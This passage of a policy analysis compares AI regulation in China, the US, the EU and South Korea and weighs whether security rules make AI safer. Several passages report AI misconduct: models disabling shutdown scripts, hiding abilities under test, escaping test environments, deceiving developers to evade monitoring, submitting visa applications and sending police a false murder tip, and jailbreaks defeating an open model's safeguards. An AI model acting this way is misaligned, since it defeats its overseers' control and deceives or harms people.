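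Large companies including DeepSeek and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, introduced watermarks, disclaimers or detection tools, according to Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025). The labeling rules followed a three-month national campaign against misuse of AI. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the regulator later sanctioned two apps from TikTok's owner ByteDance, Jianying and Jimeng AI, for breaking the rules. The labels help people recognize scams, such as a fake video of a relative asking for money, and also help officials trace fake videos of political leaders.

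China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on January 1, 2026. A new Article 20 promises state support for AI research, training data and computing power. It also calls for better ethical norms and "risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision", as translated in Haynes Boone's *Strictest Amendment to China's Cyber Security Law in Effect*. The article gives AI companies no specific new duty, but other changes to the law are stricter. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the maximum fine for failing to protect an ordinary network rose from 100,000 yuan to 2 million yuan (about $286,000) if the consequences are grave. For operators of critical infrastructure, it rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan in the worst cases. The law now also covers any conduct abroad that endangers China's cybersecurity, not only attacks on critical infrastructure.

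Rules for human-like companions followed on July 15, 2026. They cover services that imitate a person's character and keep up an emotional relationship with the user. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes a complete ban on virtual partners and relatives for minors. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other companions. Providers must identify minors and give them a special mode with time limits, and parents must be able to block characters and see a summary of how their child uses the service. If a user of any age threatens suicide, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Providers must also remind users who show signs of dependence that they are talking to an AI.

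A provider must assess the safety of its AI companion before launch and again when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check a companion's assessment and filings before listing it. Fines are capped at 200,000 yuan, even when someone's life or health has been harmed, so a large company has more reason to fear an order to shut the service down.

The companion rules also repeat the usual political bans and add one on "historical nihilism", the Party's term for accounts of its past that it disapproves of. So even rules that mainly protect lonely teenagers contain political controls, as the following provisions show.

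| Provision | Whom it mainly protects |
|---|---|
| Ban on inciting subversion or harming the nation's image | The party-state |
| Bans on discrimination and on misusing personal data | Users and the public |
| No virtual partners or relatives for minors | Users |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Both |
| Ban on false and harmful information | Both, though officials decide what is false |
| Duty to report users' illegal activities | Both |
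| Penalties for cyberattacks from abroad | The state and the public, against foreign attackers |

### Frontier risks in official documents

Chinese officials increasingly discuss the danger of people losing control of advanced AI. A framework published under the CAC's guidance in September 2024 warned that future systems might copy themselves, obtain resources and seek power. The 2025 version strengthened the warning and described a sudden leap in intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In July 2026, President Xi Jinping said that AI should always remain under human control.

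The newest version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), comes from TC260, the committee that also administers the chatbot standard. The framework warns that AI has begun to improve itself in ways people may be unable to predict or control. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities when they noticed a test, or escaped a test environment and entered real outside systems. The committee criticizes closed models because outsiders cannot easily check their safeguards, and open models because users can remove the safeguards. The criticism of open models applies to many of China's own leading developers.

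The same framework calls AI innovation the "first priority". It is advice from a standards committee and carries no penalties. The CAC and other agencies went a little further in May 2026 with guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Under these guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and reversing an agent's improper actions, and users should keep the final decision.

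China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) links the country's stricter enforcement that year to labeling and new rules for particular sectors. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern in the 2025 framework about loss of control and abuse of open models, alongside the Party's "unwavering focus" on information content. The 90 percent test fits that focus because it measures whether a chatbot's answers are acceptable, not whether the model could help someone attack a power grid. The US government's main pre-release test, by contrast, covers hacking but not the content of ordinary answers.

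### Keeping technology in and foreign chips out

Besides its retaliatory export controls, China restricts several kinds of AI capability from leaving the country. In August 2020, while Trump was trying to force a sale of TikTok, Beijing added personalized recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports. That gave it a say over any sale that included TikTok's algorithm.

Companies also need a security assessment to send abroad large amounts of personal data or any "important data", a category that officials can define broadly. China has loosened these rules as well. In March 2024 the CAC exempted many routine transfers and raised the main threshold for ordinary personal data from 100,000 people to 1 million. Foreign companies had complained about the old rules, and China wanted their investment.

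Limits on AI researchers' travel are less formal. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. Other reports said that DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. No published rule sets out who faces such limits, so outsiders cannot tell how many researchers they affect.

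The Manus case shows that Beijing will block a foreign takeover to keep an AI company, even one based abroad. Manus, which makes AI agents, had Chinese founders but had moved its headquarters to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, for a reported $2 billion or more. China's Commerce Ministry announced a review within days, and the Financial Times later reported that the authorities had barred two founders from leaving the country. In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment prohibited the purchase and told the companies to undo it. American chip rules similarly apply outside the United States, to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

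China also presses its companies to avoid American chips. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chip contained a back door, which Nvidia denied. The regulator then reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. By November, according to Reuters, new state-funded data centers could use only Chinese AI chips. China continued this policy in 2026, when it was reluctant to allow imports of Nvidia's H200 chips.

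In the short run the pressure hurts Chinese developers more than American ones, but officials also worry that Washington will cut off the supply later. TC260's framework lists this as a safety risk and attributes it to unnamed countries that use export controls to interrupt deliveries of chips and software. American export controls, which are security rules, have thus become a reason for a Chinese *anquan* rule. Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei also gain customers from the policy and may have encouraged it for that reason.

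### Promotion

China's main program to promote AI is AI Plus, which the State Council, the country's cabinet, launched in August 2025. It aims to bring AI into science, industry, consumer goods, health care and government. It calls for new devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users or uses by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, though officials have left how to measure this somewhat open. The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, extends AI Plus across the economy.

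*人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), by the state research institute CAICT, compares this policy to a flywheel in which innovation leads to new uses, which lead to more innovation. The institute wants a "safety core" inside the flywheel, on the theory that an unsafe industry will not keep growing.

The government supports the program financially. By October 2026, a state AI fund of 60 billion yuan (more than $8 billion) had invested in a number of projects, according to headlines in Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). A separate 800 billion yuan of state-backed financing went to several fields, including AI and the digital economy. Some local governments give companies vouchers for computing power. Others have reportedly cut electricity bills by up to half for data centers that use Chinese chips, a subsidy that also supports the campaign against American chips. MLex's *China's generative AI startups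 rise 28% in first half of 2026* reports 55,000 new companies in those six months.

Exemptions cost the state less and may help developers more. The 2023 measures do not apply to companies, universities and other organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a laboratory can train and test a model without registering it, and a factory can run one on its production line. The companion rules do not cover customer service, work assistants, education or scientific research, which are largely the uses that AI Plus promotes. These exemptions give employees and others affected by a company's internal AI less protection, although the 2021 personal information law gives people some rights against automated decisions.

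China has also put off a general AI law. The State Council planned in 2023 to draft one, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), but dropped it from its list for 2025. The government instead added an AI article to the Cybersecurity Law, which Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First Ever AI Clause* (2025) describes as a move toward rules for particular sectors. At a press conference on November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning commission, promised that China would speed up work on comprehensive AI legislation, but this promise does not yet count as tightening.

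### Domestic politics or rivalry

China's approach only partly matches the American one. Both governments have tightened security rules and helped their developers, and neither requires every developer to test new frontier models for dangerous abilities. But China has also tightened its safety rules on labeling AI-generated content and on AI companions. These rules fall almost entirely on Chinese companies, because the leading American chatbots are not available in mainland China. If the government had considered only the burden on Chinese companies relative to their American rivals, it would have loosened them.

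One explanation is that the Party controls content for domestic political reasons that did not arise from the rivalry. It censored websites and social media long before it worried about American chatbots, and the phrase that defines who must register comes from rules older than ChatGPT. Zou and Zhang also read the 2023 measures as aimed particularly at information content. On this view, the Party would want to censor a chatbot that can discuss politics with millions of people even if the United States had no AI industry.

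Others think rivalry matters more, at least to when the rules ease and tighten. Their best evidence is the revision of the 2023 measures. The CAC published a draft in April, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. The draft would have required companies to ensure that their training data was accurate and their chatbots' answers were true. The final version, published three months later, requires only "effective measures" to improve accuracy. It also drops a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced banned content, and adds the exemption for research and internal use. The main political bans and the duty to uphold "core socialist values" stayed.

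So the regulators eased the rules that would have slowed developers and kept those that protect the Party. Fear of falling behind America is a plausible reason, but companies and scholars had also objected to the draft. The CAC issued the draft alone, but six other bodies, including the planning commission and the science and industry ministries, joined it in issuing the final version. Ministries responsible for growth might have asked for the same changes even without a foreign rival.

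Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment have proposed that confidence matters most, with officials easing the rules when they fear that China is behind and tightening them when they feel secure. This fits the easing of 2023 and the new rules that followed DeepSeek's success in 2025, and would also explain why China tightened its rules as the rivalry intensified. But officials' confidence is hard to measure except by the rules they make. New harms are a simpler explanation for some of the timing, since few people had an AI companion in 2022. Rivalry also gives China little reason to loosen the companion rules, because they exempt research and work tools and so barely reduce the capability it wants for competing with America.

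The two explanations are compatible. In the earlier model, a political need for control raises the direct benefit of strict rules. That makes the rules stricter at every level of rivalry but does not affect how they change as rivalry grows. Political need would then explain why China's content rules are so strict, and rivalry could help explain why they exempt research and business.

A general AI law would show whether China will keep regulating public AI services more strictly than AI development. If the law places heavy duties on laboratories and on companies' internal use of AI, Chinese officials will have imposed a burden on development that they have avoided since 2023. The current division will continue if the law mostly collects existing rules on public services.

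## Safety rules that tightened despite the rivalry

Like China, the United States and the European Union tightened some safety rules as the rivalry intensified. Since 2025 three American states have passed laws on frontier models, the European Union has begun regulating developers of general-purpose models, and Congress has made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes. Competition with China therefore does not weaken every safety rule. But most of the new rules cost frontier developers little, and lawmakers dropped many of the costlier proposals.

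### Three state laws on frontier models

California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 all aim to prevent catastrophes. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The other two states use nearly the same definition.

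| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025; amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| What they publish | Safety framework; report on each new model | Same | Same, plus audit results |
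| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

California makes large developers write and publish their own safety frameworks. In its framework, a developer must explain how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The framework must also cover models that only the developer's staff use. The state sets no minimum standard for the framework, but the attorney general can seek a fine if a developer doesn't follow its own. A developer may weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

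The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must send the state's emergency office confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It may not punish safety staff who warn the authorities about a catastrophic danger. Frontier developers with less revenue have lighter duties, and the law sets no fines for them.

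California defines reportable incidents narrowly. Most of the listed incidents involve actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The exception is when a model, outside a test, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, eight days after Trump's order against state AI laws. She had already agreed with legislators to soften the act through amendments. The text she signed allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to JD Supra. The agreed amendments lowered those limits to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that they also replaced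 a threshold based on the cost of computing with one based on revenue. Legislators had removed compulsory outside evaluations and whistleblower protections from earlier versions, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank.

New York's final RAISE Act is stricter than California's law in some ways. It gives developers less time to report incidents and lets a new office in the state's financial regulator write further rules (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). New York could therefore tighten some requirements without a new vote in the legislature.

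Only Illinois requires an independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the audit as an annual check of whether the developer complies with the law, so a developer with an undemanding framework might pass easily. Sources disagree about the deadline for reporting incidents. CSIS, whose analysis ends in June 2026, gives 15 days, but a summary published after the signing, Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), gives 72 hours. The Illinois bill had sponsors from both parties, while California's had only Democratic sponsors.

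Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have essentially created a national framework. That may be true for the few companies with enough revenue to be covered, since they can use much the same framework and model reports in all three states.

### SB 53 and the bill that Newsom vetoed

Skeptics can reasonably object that these laws are too weak to count as evidence against a general loosening of safety rules. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a much stronger bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, in September 2024 and signed Wiener's SB 53 a year later.

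| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down | No specific duty |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a published risk summary |
| Outside audit | Required | Optional |
| Data centers | Must check customers who may be training a covered model | No duty |
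| Oversight | New state board | Existing emergency office and attorney general |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so a violation involving even the cheapest of them could have led to a fine of more than $10 million. Under SB 53, a fine for one violation amounts to at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. Legislators also weakened SB 53 while considering it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes made to satisfy opponents, including a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million and the removal of audits that would have started in 2030. By then Anthropic supported the bill, but several business groups still opposed it or wanted more changes.

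Newsom's veto is weak evidence that fear of China kept the law modest. In the passages of his veto message that the committee quotes, he did not mention a foreign rival. He warned that SB 1047 could hold back innovation and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He also argued that the bill imposed strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model.

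California might have gone further with SB 1047, but whether a rule tightened should be judged against the law before it. Before 2026, no state required a developer to publish a safety framework or keep to it. Legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all of them reported enough. The law may mainly make it harder for developers to quietly drop the commitments in their frameworks. Still, California can't use SB 53 to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model unless the release breaks the company's own framework.

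### General-purpose models in Europe and South Korea

The EU regulates more models than the American states do. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers that offer general-purpose models there to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws, and the European Commission's AI Office can apply the same rules to smaller models that it considers equally risky. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that in May 2026 three models exceeded the American threshold and about 15 more exceeded only the European one. Developers often keep secret how much computation they used, so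 the true numbers may be higher.

The European duties also cover more kinds of harm. A developer must consider large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It must report even one death, while the American definition of a catastrophe requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

The AI Act describes these duties only broadly. A voluntary code of practice fills in the details, and developers can follow it or show in another way that they comply with the act. The code sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. It also calls for outside evaluation, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators. Most leading American developers signed the code in 2025. Meta refused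 but must still obey the act.

In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or remove it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could face a fine of $300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The EU did not postpone these duties when it delayed its high-risk rules.

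South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to tell users when a product uses generative AI, label the output, and provide risk management and human oversight for "high-impact" uses such as medical care and hiring. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The act also promotes the Korean AI industry, so legislators pursued safety rules and growth together.

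### Sexual deepfakes and chatbots used by children

Republicans and Democrats who disagree about frontier models have found it easier to agree on sexual deepfakes. Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on May 19, 2025. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025), last updated that December, lists no other law under "enacted legislation". The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a real person without consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The House passed the bill 409 to 2. Ted Cruz, who argued that a patchwork of state AI rules would help China, was one of its two lead sponsors in the Senate.

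Most American states also have laws against sexual deepfakes. Britain has gone further than the federal act by making it a crime to create such an image of an adult without consent, even if nobody publishes it. After Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced sexualized images of real women and children in early 2026, European lawmakers added their new ban on tools for making such images.

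Congress has done less about other deepfakes. According to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a bill by two Republicans against using AI to impersonate people for fraud had not advanced beyond introduction by August. A broad right to control digital copies of one's voice and face might restrict many more companies and lawful uses than a rule against sexual images does.

Minors' use of chatbots has also led to laws. California has a law on companion chatbots, and since November 2025 New York has required them to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and remind users that they are not talking to a human. Australia requires companion services to keep minors away from sexual content and material that encourages self-harm. In December 2025 a US House subcommittee approved more than a dozen bills on online harm to children, some of which covered chatbots. According to Tech Policy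 Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, many of the narrower bills had support from both parties, but broader ones led to disputes about enforcement and whether federal rules should override state laws.

Even here, some lawmakers have objected to stricter rules. In October 2025 Newsom signed California's companion chatbot law but vetoed a bill that would have barred companies from offering companions to minors unless the chatbots could not foreseeably harm them. He feared the bill could amount to a complete ban. The law he signed lets companies keep serving minors if they add disclosures, reminders and safeguards.

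### Federal action on frontier models

Congress was slower to act on frontier models. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, John Kennedy was about to introduce an AI "kill switch" bill, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill, but none of these proposals had a date for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on a joint bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

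The White House tried to act without a new law after incidents involving Anthropic's models. In October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. Philadelphia police also said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that the White House's AI task force then called reporting and repairing such incidents "not optional" for every AI company. But the task force did not say what would happen to a company that did not report an incident, so its statement is better classed as pressure than as a tighter rule. SB 53 probably would not have required a report, because these incidents apparently injured nobody.

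The task force has also agreed that six AI companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, a year before Illinois's audits begin. The companies promised these audits voluntarily, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

Three bills introduced or revised in late 2026 would go much further. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a program for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

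| Bill | Main sponsors | Who evaluates models | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government staff inside companies | Binding safety standards; limits on the pace of development |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff | Independent organizations | Approval required before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Trahan | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |

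The SAFE AI Act, the strictest proposal, would let CAISI, the government's AI testing body, limit how quickly a company's models may become more capable and require human oversight of AI research. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months.

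Sponsors have also changed their position on state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan drafted in June, the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but thought it harmful overall because it would preempt state laws. None of the three later bills would override stronger state laws.

None of the three bills had become law by early December, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress. Democrats take control of Congress in January after winning the midterm elections, which makes hearings and votes on such bills more likely. Trump can veto them, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy.

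The rivalry still affects how supporters present safety rules. Obernolte said the original FRONTIER Act would keep the United States as the global leader in AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Another Republican, Nathaniel Moran, has urged his party to respond to voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast.

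### Why these rules tightened

Visible harm best explains the rules on deepfakes and children's use of chatbots. Parents of teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots testified to the Senate in September 2025, and victims of sexual deepfakes campaigned for the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Few politicians want to defend either harm as necessary to beat China.

But California passed SB 53 before any model was known to have caused the kind of catastrophe the law describes. Washington's interest in frontier models grew after Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 showed what a model could do, though it had not yet caused such a disaster. Visible harm also doesn't always produce a rule. The job applicants suing Workday say its software discriminated against them, yet federal agencies have retreated from this kind of case.

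Another explanation is that state lawmakers are not responsible for foreign policy. They answer for hospitals, schools and local jobs, and voters are unlikely to blame an Illinois legislator if America loses its lead over China. Governor JB Pritzker gave a different reason when he signed Illinois's law. He said many people in Washington were captive to special interests that profit from a lack of regulation, the Springfield Business Journal reported.

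Several cases count against this explanation. Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and South Korea's national parliament, which also has to worry about foreign competitors, passed the AI Basic Act. Colorado's legislators have no more responsibility for foreign policy than Illinois's, but they replaced their AI Act with a weaker law. State politicians can also fear losing companies to other states, which gives them a similar but smaller incentive.

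A large market gives lawmakers more freedom to regulate, because a company that leaves to avoid the rules loses many customers. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) predicts that many frontier developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, much as global companies did with Europe's privacy law. A developer might not escape SB 53 by moving its headquarters out of California, because the law's definition of a developer does not depend on where the company is based. Lawmakers' leverage can be strong enough to keep a company in the market despite its objections, as when Meta refused to sign the European code but stayed in Europe.

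Market size better explains lawmakers' ability to enforce a strict rule than their desire for one. The EU delayed its high-risk rules even though its market was still huge. Texas, whose economy is larger than New York's, passed a much narrower AI law in 2025 than its sponsor had first proposed. South Korea has a far smaller market than the EU but still regulated large models, though it kept its fines very low.

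The light burden on developers explains more of the cases. CSIS found that the heaviest US state proposals failed, while moderate ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. New York and California both dropped mandatory outside evaluations before their laws were final. Deepfake laws mostly burden the people who publish the images and the platforms that host them. In the model described earlier, rivalry gives a country no reason to loosen a safety rule that slows neither side's AI development, so these laws fit the relative-burden argument.

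Illinois's audit and the European duties are harder to explain this way. An annual audit is still cheap for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, but the European duties are broader and the possible fines much larger. Under the model, another possible reason for Europe's rules is that the burden falls largely on foreign developers, since American and Chinese companies build most of the AI models above the EU's threshold. But European governments also worried about their own companies. CSIS reports that member states were reluctant from the start to regulate frontier developers, and France and Germany tried to soften the rules in 2023.

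Officials have one less reason to loosen a rule that barely slows AI research, but they may still withdraw it. The withdrawn federal guidance on AI in lending and hiring did almost nothing to slow frontier research, but the Trump administration objected to it for other reasons.

If the United States or China adopted a burdensome limit on frontier development mainly to protect the public, that would be a stronger counterexample than any of these. The SAFE AI Act's power to restrict how fast models improve would be such a limit, but it exists only in a discussion draft.

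## Whether tighter security makes AI safer

Looser safety rules would harm the public less if security rules protected people from some of the same dangers. Partly for this reason, some people who fear catastrophic AI accidents also support chip controls and tight security for model weights. They argue that securing weights keeps dangerous models from criminals and hostile states, that a longer lead over China gives American developers time to be careful, and that security law gives governments powers and skills they can also use for safety. Critics reply that secrecy and denying technology to rivals can make AI more dangerous.

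### Keeping dangerous models from thieves

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that North Korea or Iran could steal the weights of a future superintelligent model and use the model to develop biological weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, included weight security in the AI safety law he proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026.

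The argument that tighter security makes AI safer rests on three assumptions: the stolen model would be dangerous in the thief's hands, better security could stop the theft, and the thief has no comparable model. Recent models' hacking abilities make the first plausible. Security is more likely to stop a criminal gang than a leading intelligence agency. The third assumption is the weakest, because anyone can download an open-weight model.

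In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and gave it only to trusted defenders. In August China's Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong cyber abilities and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the US government's testers also rated GLM-5.3 the open-weight model most capable at hacking.

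In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that its maker had published but not yet delivered to users. The model built working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each, so a gang with that much money has less reason to steal a model from Anthropic.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had leaked in April. He thought a leak would have brought more attacks sooner, but not a new kind of danger. After a wave of serious software flaws and reported hacks that people called "Black October", Lambert (2026) largely stood by this view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted he was nervous about it.

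### How far open models are behind

If open models eventually match a closed model, guarding the closed model's weights only delays criminals' access to its abilities. The length of the delay depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the score of the best open model on a general index and looked back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. Several other estimates use a similar comparison. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the research group's estimates of the general gap, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looks at hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

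| Estimate (2026) | Ability | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | Best open models since January | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December | General | Amazon Ergo (US) | 177 days |

These estimates don't show a clear trend. AISI had measured a hacking gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so by its tests the gap shrank. Epoch AI's estimate of the general gap rose slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026.

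The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which inflates a model's scores. Companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. A thief who stole an unreleased model could therefore gain more than the table suggests, which strengthens the case for guarding its weights.

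### Using a lead to buy time

Aschenbrenner thought the leading country could "cash in" part of its lead, for example by delaying development for six months to make sure its systems were safe. He thought a two-year lead would leave room for this but a two-month lead would not. Amodei made the same argument in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, suggesting that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that time on safety. He preferred export controls to developing AI faster, because faster development leaves less time for caution.

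The argument has four premises:

1. Security rules lengthen the lead.
2. The leader spends part of the lead on caution.
3. The extra time makes its AI safer.
4. The benefit survives when the rival catches up.

Graylin and Rosenwasser reject the claim that chip controls lengthen the American lead, because they find that the gap with China narrowed during three years of restrictions. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that controls alone will gain little time, because smugglers evade them and developers learn to do more with less computing power. The controls may still slow Chinese developers, who might have caught up sooner with more chips. Chatham House accepts that the controls limit their computing power, and Amodei considers the controls a major reason for the American lead.

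Whatever the cause, the lead is now far shorter than in Amodei's example. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Chinese, so by Raschka's measure the American lead among publicly available models is at most about three months (93 days). Amodei would have spent a quarter of a two-year lead on safety, which is six months, but a quarter of 93 days is only about three weeks.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts safety plans by how much time would be available for them. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years, and a determined US government might provide one to three years. A company relying on its own lead might have two to nine months. The last case is closest to the present situation.

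A company with such a short lead may not use it to take precautions. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes that a developer 1 to 12 months ahead would tend to continue development, even at a large risk of AI taking over. A national lead also doesn't protect an American company from its American competitors. Amodei argued in 2025 that a law could make all of them take the same precautions. In that case, the lead lowers the competitive risk of a safety law but cannot replace it, and Congress has not passed one.

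Anthropic's policy shows how hard it is for one company to promise restraint. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, before its February 2026 rewrite, the policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time.

The limited release of Mythos is the best example of a company using its lead to be cautious. According to Fasano and colleagues, it helped defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a similar model. But defenders still have to fix the flaws, and users have to install the fixes. The Firefox experiment shows that even publishing a fix can help attackers if users receive it too late. Extra time may help less with problems that are harder to define than a software flaw, such as determining whether a model is hiding its intentions.

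Anthropic's restraint did not stop Z.ai from releasing a model with similar abilities and weak safeguards within months. Aschenbrenner wanted the leader to impose safety norms on everyone else, as he thinks the United States did with nuclear weapons by offering peaceful technology to countries that gave them up. Amodei now proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips, coordinate safety rules and deny chips to adversaries. Either plan would probably take longer to carry out than the current lead will last.

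### Security powers and expertise

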